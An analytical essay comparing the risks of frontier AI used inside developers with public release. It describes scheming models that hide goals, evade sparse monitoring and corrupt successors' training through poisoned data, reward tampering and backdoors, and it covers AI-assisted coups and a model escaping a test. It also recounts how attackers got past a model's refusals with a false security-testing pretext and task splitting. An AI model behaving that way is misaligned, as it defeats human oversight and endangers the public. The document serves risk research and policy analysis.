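# Does the internal use of frontier AI carry the highest stakes?

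## What internal deployment is and what the claim says

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build such models. Most people use them through products such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or a programming interface on which other firms build their own services. Offering a model this way is called public deployment, or public release. The term also covers open weights, where a developer lets anyone download the model and run it. Internal deployment, or internal use, is when a company's own staff use its models, for example to write code, run experiments and analyse data. They often do so for weeks or months before customers get access, and some models are never released to customers.

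Since 2025 several research groups have warned about the dangers of this internal use. The strongest version of the warning is that the most dangerous use of a frontier model takes place inside the company that built it, above all when the model helps to build its successors. One objection is that public release gives millions of people access to a model, some of them malicious, while a company's own staff are few, known and expert. Another is that a period of internal use gives the developer time to find faults before release. Whether the claim holds up against these objections depends a good deal on how one defines "internal use" and "most dangerous".

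### What counts as internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing ...". Later writers adopt or dispute this definition, which comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A model consists of its architecture and its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Stix and colleagues write "system" rather than "model" because a system also includes the prompts and databases around the model, which strongly affect what it can do. On that reading, a released model that runs inside the company under different instructions can count as a system that only the company has.

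Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls "internal deployment" an umbrella term. Internal use may be temporary or last for the model's whole life, and it may serve the legal department or the research teams. The model may do anything from small, self-contained jobs to, in future, very large parts of the company's work.

In the simplest case of internal deployment, a company's staff use a model that it has not released. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff a model trained for very long tasks, saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and paused access.

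Staff may also use a released model with fewer safeguards than the public version has. Public safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting access and monitoring use. A helpful-only model complies with every request because the developer left refusal training out or removed it. Such models have legitimate uses. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview to test how much the model helps people with virology protocols, where refusals would have obscured the answer. They count an in-house version of a public model as internal use if it has more capability, wider access or weaker filters.

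Agents are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or the internet. A developer can set an agent to work on the company's own code with no person approving each step. This is already common enough for outsiders to study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could also see the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, which monitors can read.

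With agents, the worry shifts from what a person might do with the model to what the model might do unasked. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues describe two ways it may arise. The developers may specify the goal badly, so that training rewards behaviour they do not want, or the model may behave well in training but not in different conditions. They call it scheming when a misaligned model hides what it is doing. The outcome they fear most from scheming is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down the system.

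Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "exclusively" in Apollo's definition. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they argue that for most purposes it hardly matters whether outsiders can also use the model. They define internal deployment as the use of a model for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. They use a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that nobody outside can use. Suppose a developer releases its best model on the day it is finished and then lets the model rewrite its training code. Under Apollo's definition, read strictly, this would not be internal deployment, but under Charnock and colleagues' definition it clearly would. Their point is a good one, and it is safest to count as internal any use of a model that only the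 developer can make, whether or not a public version exists.

### How it differs from public use

Stix and colleagues distinguish internal from public deployment by three features: the system itself, privileged access to it, and privileged application of it.

The system may be less well tested and less restrained than its public counterpart. A developer may learn much of what a model can do by using it internally before customers get it. Safeguards often reduce capability somewhat, which gives a company a reason to loosen them for its own staff, and the commercial reasons for building good ones (reputation, customers who want reliability) are weaker for internal use. The system may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as reading the company's code and security arrangements, writing the code that trains the next model, and executing changes on its own. *Internal Deployment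 Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds the ability to launch training runs.

Privileged access concerns who may use the system. That could be the whole company, selected teams, or a few executives. Widening access increases the number of people who might misuse the model, but also the number who would notice if someone did. An employee who can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, could tell the model to serve the employee's own interests. Security specialists call this an insider threat, meaning that someone with legitimate access misuses, steals or tampers with the model. Stix and colleagues also count other AI systems as possible users, perhaps in some cases the only ones.

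Privileged application is what the company does with the system. Uses range from helping a person with a query, to taking over parts of a project, to acting as a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions and may replace whole teams. The application that matters most to the dispute is automated AI research, the use of AI models to design, train and test new AI models. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the result could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems ever faster.

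Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this comparison was conjecture in April 2025, because they had no public evidence about what permissions internal systems held. Their three features are best read as a list of ways internal use can differ from public use, and how much it does differ at a given company is an empirical question.

### Tests and training runs

Models in training or under test are inside the company, but it is not obvious that anyone is using them. Kwon and Casper consider a system internally deployed once it is functioning, doing tasks and producing value for the company, and in development before that. The definition based on privileged tasks gives a similar answer, since evaluating other models is privileged work but being evaluated is not. In January 2025, however, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned that a model with unintended goals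 could cause trouble even during training or fine-tuning. Pistillo concludes that research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the European Union's AI Act, so the boundary also has some legal weight.

The incidents of 2026 fall on both sides of this line. The failure of OpenAI's long-running model is a clear case of internal use, because staff were using the model at the time. The best-known incident is harder to place. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model running under reduced safeguards. According to the company's technical report, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, a small number of staff also used this model for research.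 The model was therefore in internal use, but it did the damage during a test.

Such an incident is good evidence of what a capable model may do with tools and few restraints, and of how well a developer contains it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary staff use, where the tasks differ and nobody is asking the model to attack anything. It also doesn't clearly favour either side of the comparison between internal deployment and public release. A developer that released every model immediately would still have to train it and should test it first, so the dangers of testing come with developing any frontier model.

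### Three meanings of "most dangerous"

People who call internal use the most dangerous use may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim may be about stakes, meaning how bad the worst plausible outcomes of a use would be, not how likely they are. It may be about expected harm, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's harm times its probability. Or it may be about risk per use, which is expected harm divided by the number of uses.

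Risk per use and total risk can rank internal and public use differently. In an invented example, the public makes a billion requests of a model in a year, each with an expected harm of 1 unit, and staff make a million requests, each with an expected harm of 100 units. Internal use is then a hundred times riskier per request, but its total expected harm is 100 million units, a tenth of the public total. Neither measure is enough to determine which use could lead to the single worst outcome, since a huge but very improbable disaster may add little to either.

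The argument from automated AI research is mainly about stakes. It requires a plausible path, even if an improbable one, from internal use to an outcome worse than any that public release could cause. The argument that public release matters more because of its scale is about expected harm, so it can be correct even if internal use has the worse worst case. The argument that a small expert staff makes internal use safer is about risk per use, because a request from a vetted employee is less likely to do harm than one from a stranger. That helps little when an agent acts without anyone making a request. The argument that internal use is a safety step is also about expected harm, but over the model's whole life, because it compares some harm inside the company with a larger harm avoided outside it.

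The factual disputes divide in the same way. A more capable model with weaker safeguards raises the risk per use, and perhaps the stakes. Poor detection mostly raises expected harm, because unnoticed misbehaviour continues. For theft, what matters is the expected harm that internal-only models add to that from public models. Delaney and colleagues doubt that ease of theft alone makes this added harm large, because they think an internal model's weights are likely no easier to steal than a public model's.

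If internal use and public release could each plausibly cause a global catastrophe, their stakes are equal, and the comparison has to rest on likelihood. Even if the stakes differ, anyone deciding where to send inspectors or spend safety budgets needs to know the expected harm of each.

### The claim in five premises

Stated in full, the argument for the highest stakes runs as follows.

1. Internal models are more capable than public ones. The gap between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use is the capability lead.
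2. Their safeguards are weaker. Helpful-only versions are the clearest example.
3. They have deeper access to the developer's systems, and the developer uses them to build their successors.
4. Outsiders see less of them. A public model generates user reports, press coverage and independent research, as Kwon and Casper point out, and an internal one generates none of these. Even in METR's assessment of the four companies, each could withdraw silently or redact its own information.
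5. The harm does not stay inside. With most products the main risk is to the consumer, but METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public without ever reaching a customer: thieves may take the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control.

The conclusion is that the worst outcomes to which a frontier model could plausibly lead run through its use inside the developer.

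The argument needs the fifth premise, because harm that stayed inside the company would be a matter only for the company and its staff. Beyond that, the argument depends mostly on deep access and the building of successors, because public users have neither. If the premise about access and successors failed, a narrower argument would remain, in which an employee or the company's leadership uses a strong model that rarely refuses requests to carry out a cyberattack, make a biological weapon or seize power. This narrower argument requires a capability lead or weak safeguards, and is stronger with both.

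The other premises could be false without weakening the claim as much. Even if the internal model were no more capable than one anyone can buy, it could still corrupt the next model's training if the developer gave it write access to the training code. Internal safeguards could be stronger than public ones and still be too weak for the access the model has, so comparing the two is, in a sense, the wrong test. Refusal training in particular does little against an agent whose own goals are at fault. If outsiders saw everything, they might stop some harms early, but this would lower the expected harm more than the stakes.

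Even if all five premises hold, they show that internal use is dangerous in distinctive ways, but not that it is the most dangerous use, because none of them covers how bad public release could be. The researchers mostly make more careful claims. Delaney and colleagues write that the risks of internal models are "sometimes greater" than those of public ones, and Stix and colleagues write that they could "potentially" exceed those of systems released earlier. The claim that internal use carries the highest stakes needs a sixth premise, that public release could not lead to an equally bad outcome. The arguments that public release is the greater danger count most against this premise.

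## The view that internal use carries the highest stakes

The case begins with a comparison between AI and ordinary products. Before selling their products, carmakers run crash tests, toymakers check for choking hazards, and medical device makers run clinical trials. This timing makes sense because customers are the people most at risk. In January 2025 METR pointed out that many AI developers had similarly designed their safety policies to check a model's safety and their own security just before public release. Outside testers, including METR, had mostly tested models at that point too.

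METR accepted that testing models just before release would be the right approach if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But it objected that theft, misuse by staff and misbehaviour by the model itself can all harm outsiders before then, so the test comes too late.

Training a model is also harder to reverse than releasing it or using it internally. If customers or staff misuse a model, the developer can cut off their access, but the weights stay on its computers, where someone may steal them even if nobody runs the model again. METR therefore preferred to compare AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone deploys them. It asked developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle.

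This is a good argument that internal use needs its own safeguards, but it doesn't show that internal use is more dangerous than public release. METR did not claim that it did, and in its footnotes it describes tests before release as probably necessary and able to prevent many harms. The pathogen comparison has the same limit, because a virus in a laboratory freezer endangers outsiders less than the same virus loose in a city. For internal use to carry the highest stakes, there must be a danger inside the company that public release cannot match.

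### What can go wrong only inside

In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney and colleagues trace the danger to a model acting on its own initiative or to an insider, perhaps working with a foreign government or a criminal group. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, direct misuse such as bioweapons development or large cyberattacks, or a copy of the weights leaving the company. The guide leaves out incompetence, such as a model writing faulty code because the task is too hard for it.

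If internal use has a worst outcome all its own, it probably comes from sabotage of research. Misuse and theft have close counterparts outside the company, since customers can try to build weapons with a public model and thieves can take its weights. Sabotage of research has none, because customers cannot alter the training of the company's next model. A saboteur inside could corrupt the training code, the data, the practice environments in which a model learns, or the AI systems that grade its answers. Delaney and colleagues think the effects could compound over time and be difficult to detect.

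For any of these harms to happen, the model or the insider needs the means, a motive and an opportunity. A developer can argue that its model is safe because one of these is missing, but Delaney and colleagues expect some of these arguments to stop working sooner than others. The argument that the model isn't able to do harm will fail first, as models improve. The argument that the developer's controls would stop it holds only as long as the controls survive regular attempts to break them. In the long run, developers will have to argue that the model has no inclination to do harm, which is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

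### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) collects routes by which a developer could lose control of its models after setting them to work on AI research. It covers only routes on which an AI system itself takes the harmful actions. The system must be doing AI research for the company, highly capable, misaligned, and inclined to scheme. Apollo does not assume that the system would carry out every action perfectly or escape notice. The central scenario, which also appears in Apollo's April 2025 primer and in a November 2026 paper, has five steps.

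The scenario starts with a model that has acquired an unintended goal without its developers noticing. In an invented example from the primer by Stix and colleagues, a company tells a model to improve AI research, and at first the results are excellent. Then the model runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objectives. Each time it quietly works around one of these, it gets more done, and its success reinforces the habit. Eventually it routinely gathers resources and avoids oversight. The example draws on instrumental convergence, which Stix and colleagues present as the hypothesis that systems with very different final goals will all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The example also requires the company to keep training the model on the results of its work, because a model with fixed weights does not acquire lasting habits in this way.

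Good tests could end the scenario here. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) doubt that current tests are good enough, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, "Hacker-Opus", and standard alignment tests failed to tell it apart from the company's production models. The experiment shows that a misaligned model could pass these tests, but not that one has. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also includes this possibility, under the name "uncontrolled AI R&D", which it defines as a model appearing to share its developers' objectives while secretly optimising for others. Such a model would be much harder to catch than one that made no effort to hide its goal.

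The company then uses the model for AI research and gives it much of the access a human researcher would have. This is the least speculative step in the scenario. By November 2026, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures measure quantity, and how they relate to research progress is uncertain, as Pistillo and colleagues concede. A company could still block the scenario by confining its agents to jobs such as making code run faster on AI chips, where they have little influence over what a successor model learns or how the company tests it, but it would then give up much of what it hopes to gain from automation.

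Next the model has to influence its successor. It could slip misleading examples into the training data or corrupt the reward model, a program that scores answers during training to determine which behaviour is strengthened. It could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. It could tamper with the tests meant to expose the result, or slow down safety research that might have prevented it. Each of these requires access to the right parts of the process and changes subtle enough to get past reviewers.

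A scheming model would find it harder to pass on a particular goal, because developers have no reliable method for giving a model the goals they want, and it would face the same difficulty with its successor. It might instead produce a model with some other unintended goal, which would have no reason to continue the plan. That successor could still be dangerous, so a weaker version of the argument still holds, in which flaws get through because the model has damaged the checks. The obvious defences are independent inspection of the training data and tests that the working model cannot read or alter.

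If the successor passes its tests, the company puts it to use and gives it more responsibility than its predecessor had. Pistillo and colleagues call the repetition of this process a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the misalignment of the one that built it and is better able to act on it. Developers trust the models more because the models do good work. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a model might first cut the cost of training to a third, and the developers respond by letting it manage large parts of the project. A company in a hurry to replace each model with a better one also has less time to examine the new one.

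Whether flaws would build up in this way is an open question. Anthropic expects that misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors", but Pistillo and colleagues label their diagram of the cycle illustrative. A flaw could also fade, because a new model is trained on a great deal of text that its predecessor did not write, although the predecessor may have helped filter it. The developer might also notice the flaw in one generation and go back to an earlier model.

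Meanwhile, people check a shrinking share of the work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about one transcript in a million, or fewer. That rate may be less alarming than it sounds, because much of the work is presumably routine and the monitors are meant to pick out what looks suspicious. The more important measure is how much gets past both the monitors and the reviewers. A company could estimate this by planting flaws and counting how many go uncaught, much as American airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Some companies have let outsiders test their monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no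 published test of the human reviewers.

Reviewing also gets harder as the work becomes more abstract. A reviewer can run a piece of code to see if it works, but a decision to spend a month on an unpromising line of safety research may look like an honest mistake. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not give the share who would have chosen it anyway, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. Each human check also becomes a bigger commercial burden as automation improves, because the remaining human steps set the pace once agents do nearly everything else. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

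For now, people can still break the chain because they keep the most important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues divide the "handoff" of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next, and they find that companies have handed off decision-making the least. People still set the broad direction of research and approve consequential steps such as deployment. Anthropic rates Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February 2026, but "leading" means that the model completes most of a task while people supervise and approve the result. Citing OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand off the rest in 2027 or 2028. An agent authorized to approve deployments could put its own successor into use.

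The argument is least developed on what happens next. Stix and colleagues suppose that the model gathers computing power, makes hidden copies of itself and covertly gains control of the company, and then perhaps launches cyberattacks on critical infrastructure around the world. They argue that by the time anyone discovers this, regaining control may be extremely difficult. Apollo Research distinguishes three degrees of losing control: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. In a bounded case, the damage may be great but people can still contain it, possibly at great cost. Pistillo and colleagues put the incidents of 2026 in the bounded category. The claim that internal use carries the highest stakes depends on strict loss of control, which nobody has yet seen, by Apollo's classification.

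One reason may be that models were not yet capable enough. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* cites the judgement in the International AI Safety Report 2026 that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, though they were improving at autonomous work and at finding loopholes in tests. That judgement dates from early 2026, and developers have since built considerably stronger models.

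The full scenario is less likely than any single step in it. If each of the five steps independently had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But the steps are not independent. A model that can hide its goals from testers can probably also hide what it does to training data, and the commercial pressure that leads companies to give agents wide access also leads them to reduce human checks. The chance of all five is therefore probably higher than the product of their separate chances, but nobody has good estimates of those chances.

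The path only has to be plausible to support a claim about stakes, and on the whole it is. Companies already use models for AI research and leave most of the checking to other models. The weak points are the assumptions that later models would inherit a specific goal and that a corrupted research programme would lead to a catastrophe outside the company. Pistillo and colleagues add that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, which would mainly leave people less time to notice and react.

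### A few people with sole access

In the other scenario, the danger comes from the model's users, even if the model does exactly what they want. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may intend to abuse it from the start or drift into doing so. Ordinary corporate wrongdoing needs the help of other people, who leave records and may object. With a capable enough model, the group could produce propaganda, find people's psychological weak points and plan complicated operations with hardly any human help. Outsiders might see nothing unusual, since the company could make very fast progress through better software, without a conspicuous purchase of new hardware.

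*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed treatment of where this could lead. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that AI systems that surpass top human experts could replace these people. It identifies three developments that would make a coup easier: a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with a hidden loyalty that tests fail to reveal, and a small group's exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

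Exclusive access matters because power is relative. If a government, rival companies and the press all have equally good models, they can fix the security holes the plotters hope to use and expose the plotters' propaganda, but they are much less likely to manage this if only the plotters have the model. Forethought describes how one company could gain such a monopoly. The company may pull far ahead of the others once AI outperforms human experts at AI research, and its leadership may then restrict the best model to itself on grounds of security or productivity. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system.

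Restricting access helps by keeping the model from other staff, but it also leaves fewer people who could refuse to go along with a plot. Forethought therefore recommends sharing powerful capabilities with several independent parties and adopting security measures that hold even against senior executives. It admits that a determined leader could remove many such protections, though not those that governments enforce.

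A coup could also exploit the way models pass flaws on to their successors. A chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them ended up in military equipment. Passing on a flaw is the weakest part of the misalignment scenario, because a scheming model has to alter its successor without its developers noticing. It is more plausible in a coup, because an executive can openly instruct the systems that do the training. Forethought points out that researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

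But this route also depends on use outside the company, because secretly loyal systems bring about a coup only once an army or a government uses them. Armies can test what they buy and buy from several suppliers. Forethought also lists heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters, and they could act without an AI company's internal models. Exclusive access is the part of the argument that depends most directly on internal use. It would let a small group design weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, or hack into military robots already in service. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions. All of this assumes AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought wrote in April 2025, and a lead that no competitor could quickly close.

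The gap has since narrowed somewhat. According to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview lets a smaller group with less expertise attack valuable digital infrastructure, and well-timed, targeted disruption might replace overwhelming force. A group that could disrupt a country this way would still be far from able to govern it. Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, access to the model so that they could strengthen their defences. Access is still privileged, but Anthropic no longer has it alone, which goes some way towards the sharing that Forethought recommends.

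The two scenarios can also merge. People planning a coup may not realise that their AI systems have goals of their own. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed for a time, until the systems took power themselves. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that attempting a coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with seizing power and could not easily use other people to control those systems. If so, a human power grab and a loss of control are partly the same risk, and adding their probabilities would count some outcomes twice.

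### Where the holders of the view differ

Pistillo and colleagues put the view most strongly, writing that Apollo's primer had anticipated that internal systems "would pose the highest risk of Loss of Control". Stix and colleagues were more careful in the primer, comparing new internal models only with public ones released earlier. A stronger model may well be riskier than its predecessors wherever people use it, so this comparison doesn't show that the same model would be more dangerous inside the company than outside.

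Kwon and Casper call internal applications "higher-stakes" for a reason that does not depend on misalignment: competition pushes companies to use their best systems internally for jobs they consider too important or too risky to offer to customers. If they are right, companies choose to keep the riskiest applications internal. One of their examples is a company using a system with full access to detailed data on users' behaviour to make its products more engaging. That could do a lot of harm, but frontier models could do much worse.

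Delaney and colleagues, who say only that the risks of internal use are distinct and sometimes greater, also propose a relative standard for judging it. Under it, a developer should argue that its internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. A strong public release from any company would therefore make internal use of an equally capable model look more acceptable, even though that model is no safer than before. The model's access to training code and security systems would still count against using it internally.

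Pistillo and colleagues limit their claim to loss of control, which makes it easier to defend than a claim about all harms. A model that helps build its successors has a route to loss of control that a customer's chatbot lacks. Their claim does not cover whether a public model used by millions could cause an equally large disaster in another way, such as through an engineered pandemic.

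## The view that public release carries the higher stakes

According to the opposing view, most of the danger comes from public use. A frontier AI company has a few thousand employees, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Those users include criminals and spies whom the company would never knowingly hire, and many people who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Users also connect the model to hospitals, banks and private devices that its developer has never seen.

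Developers sometimes act as if public release carries the higher stakes. In April 2026 Anthropic had no plans to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, although its own staff had been using the model since late February. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic made this choice because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, so broad access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. The decision is weak evidence that internal use is safe, because a company has an interest in judging its own use leniently. It is better evidence that release adds a large risk, because Anthropic gave up sales to avoid it.

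### Why the danger might begin with use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the theory behind this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI, as they have of other powerful tools, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

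"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products, deciding to use a product, and its gradual spread through society. It argues that both benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. On this view, the important factor is power, the ability to change one's environment, and a model gets power only when people connect it to things and let it act.

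One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-records company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis in old records but was no help with a new patient. Similarly, the makers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot apparently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and it behaved bizarrely in longer ones.

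The essay treats deliberate misuse in much the same way. A request for a persuasive email does not reveal whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that refusal training will always be a weak defence, and that the main protection has to come from measures such as email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order materials for biological weapons. If they are right, the danger of a public model depends largely on how well the rest of society has prepared.

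They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its probability is above zero. They argue that a system must do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that earlier stage. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, extends the argument to AI that improves itself. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is a serious objection to the scenario where a flaw passes from one internal model to the next, because a corrupted model would still have to overcome the outside world's defences to cause a catastrophe.

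But deployment includes internal use as well as public release. A company that uses agents to work on its own code has already deployed the technology, and probably faster than any of its customers. The obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere, such as regulators and unfamiliar products, are weakest at a company using a model it built. If Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is right, AI companies should be among the first places where risks from heavy use appear.

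The early trials they point to also give little protection against a model that behaves well until people trust it. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for and that better AI will help to detect. But in the "Hacker-Opus" experiment, standard tests failed to identify a deliberately misaligned model, which is a reason to doubt that the problem is close to solved.

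Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI use inside developers carries some danger. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with researchers who expect progress to accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in the magazine Asterisk. According to an abstract of the statement, the two groups agree on policies that include preventing unmonitored self-improvement. A person can therefore think that most risk arises in public use and still want outsiders to watch what developers do internally.

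Critics dispute the theory itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, rejects, among other main claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that society can give speculative risks a low priority. If AI spreads quickly, society has less time to prepare, which makes public release look more dangerous. If speculative risks deserve a higher priority, internal use looks more dangerous as well. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

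Slow adoption does not protect against malicious users. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in 2026 that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restricting what companies may release. Replying in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

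They still prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting access, because adversaries can match the best models within months, and they want defenders to have those models too. Their theory supports the view that harm comes mainly through wide use, but they do not conclude that developers should keep their models to themselves.

### Attacks through public products

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, to break into organisations' computers. The company described the operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and named the group GTG-1002. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into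 a handful of them.

The attackers bypassed Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. A program they had built tracked the operation and passed the jobs to many copies of Claude, which mapped networks, wrote attack code, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

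People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example from the report, a human operator spent two to ten minutes while Claude worked for one to four hours. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But the attackers had to check the results, because Claude's findings were often exaggerated and sometimes included passwords that did not work.

The attackers needed neither an unreleased model nor access to Anthropic's internal systems, and most of their other tools were open-source programs. The case does not establish how much difference Claude made. A well-funded state group could have attacked the same targets without it, and Anthropic does not estimate how many of the break-ins would have failed without Claude.

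Cases from 2026 give a better idea of what release changes. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an Anthropic report covering December 2025 to August 2026, describes an espionage group, probably linked to the Russian state, that used AI agents to rebuild its malware automatically whenever a security product detected it. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

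The same report covers much smaller operators. One French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations were undergraduates. These cases are better evidence of the effect of release than the state operations are, because states already had skilled hackers. Anthropic believes that a year earlier, campaigns on this scale would have required many skilled operators.

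Banning accounts is only a partial defense against misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, but that number leaves out attackers whom the company didn't catch. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An attacker with a stolen key looks like the legitimate customer it belongs to, and that customer pays for the attack. A company that releases a model therefore has to worry about its customers' security as well as their intentions.

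Public products can also harm people without any attacker. Chatbots tend to flatter their users and agree with them (sycophancy), and many customers, unlike the developer's staff, do not know this. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor mention "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that such flattery may encourage, as a harm that surprised most observers. They also note that AI had not been used to manipulate elections in the way many people predicted, so widespread use does not lead to every harm people fear.

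This is stronger evidence about expected harm than about stakes. Victims lost data and money, and some attacks exposed people to further danger, but none came close to a global catastrophe. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and it says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, but the finding suggests that a developer can release a very capable model without giving all of its abilities to every criminal who uses it.

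### Releases that nobody can undo

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can ban a user, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, warned the victims and improved its detection systems. If the group had used a downloaded model on its own computers, there would have been no accounts to ban, and no AI company could have noticed the attack.

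Publishing a model's weights removes this control permanently. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Open release is therefore harder to reverse than either training a model or releasing it while keeping it on the developer's own servers. METR called training harder to reverse than release, but it was comparing training with the second kind of release.

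Delaney and colleagues warn that thieves who stole a model's weights could remove its safety measures, automate their own AI research and misuse the model on a large scale. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same with an open-weight model. So if the risk of theft is a reason to think internal use is dangerous, openly releasing an equally capable model must be more dangerous in that respect, because anyone can then download the weights.

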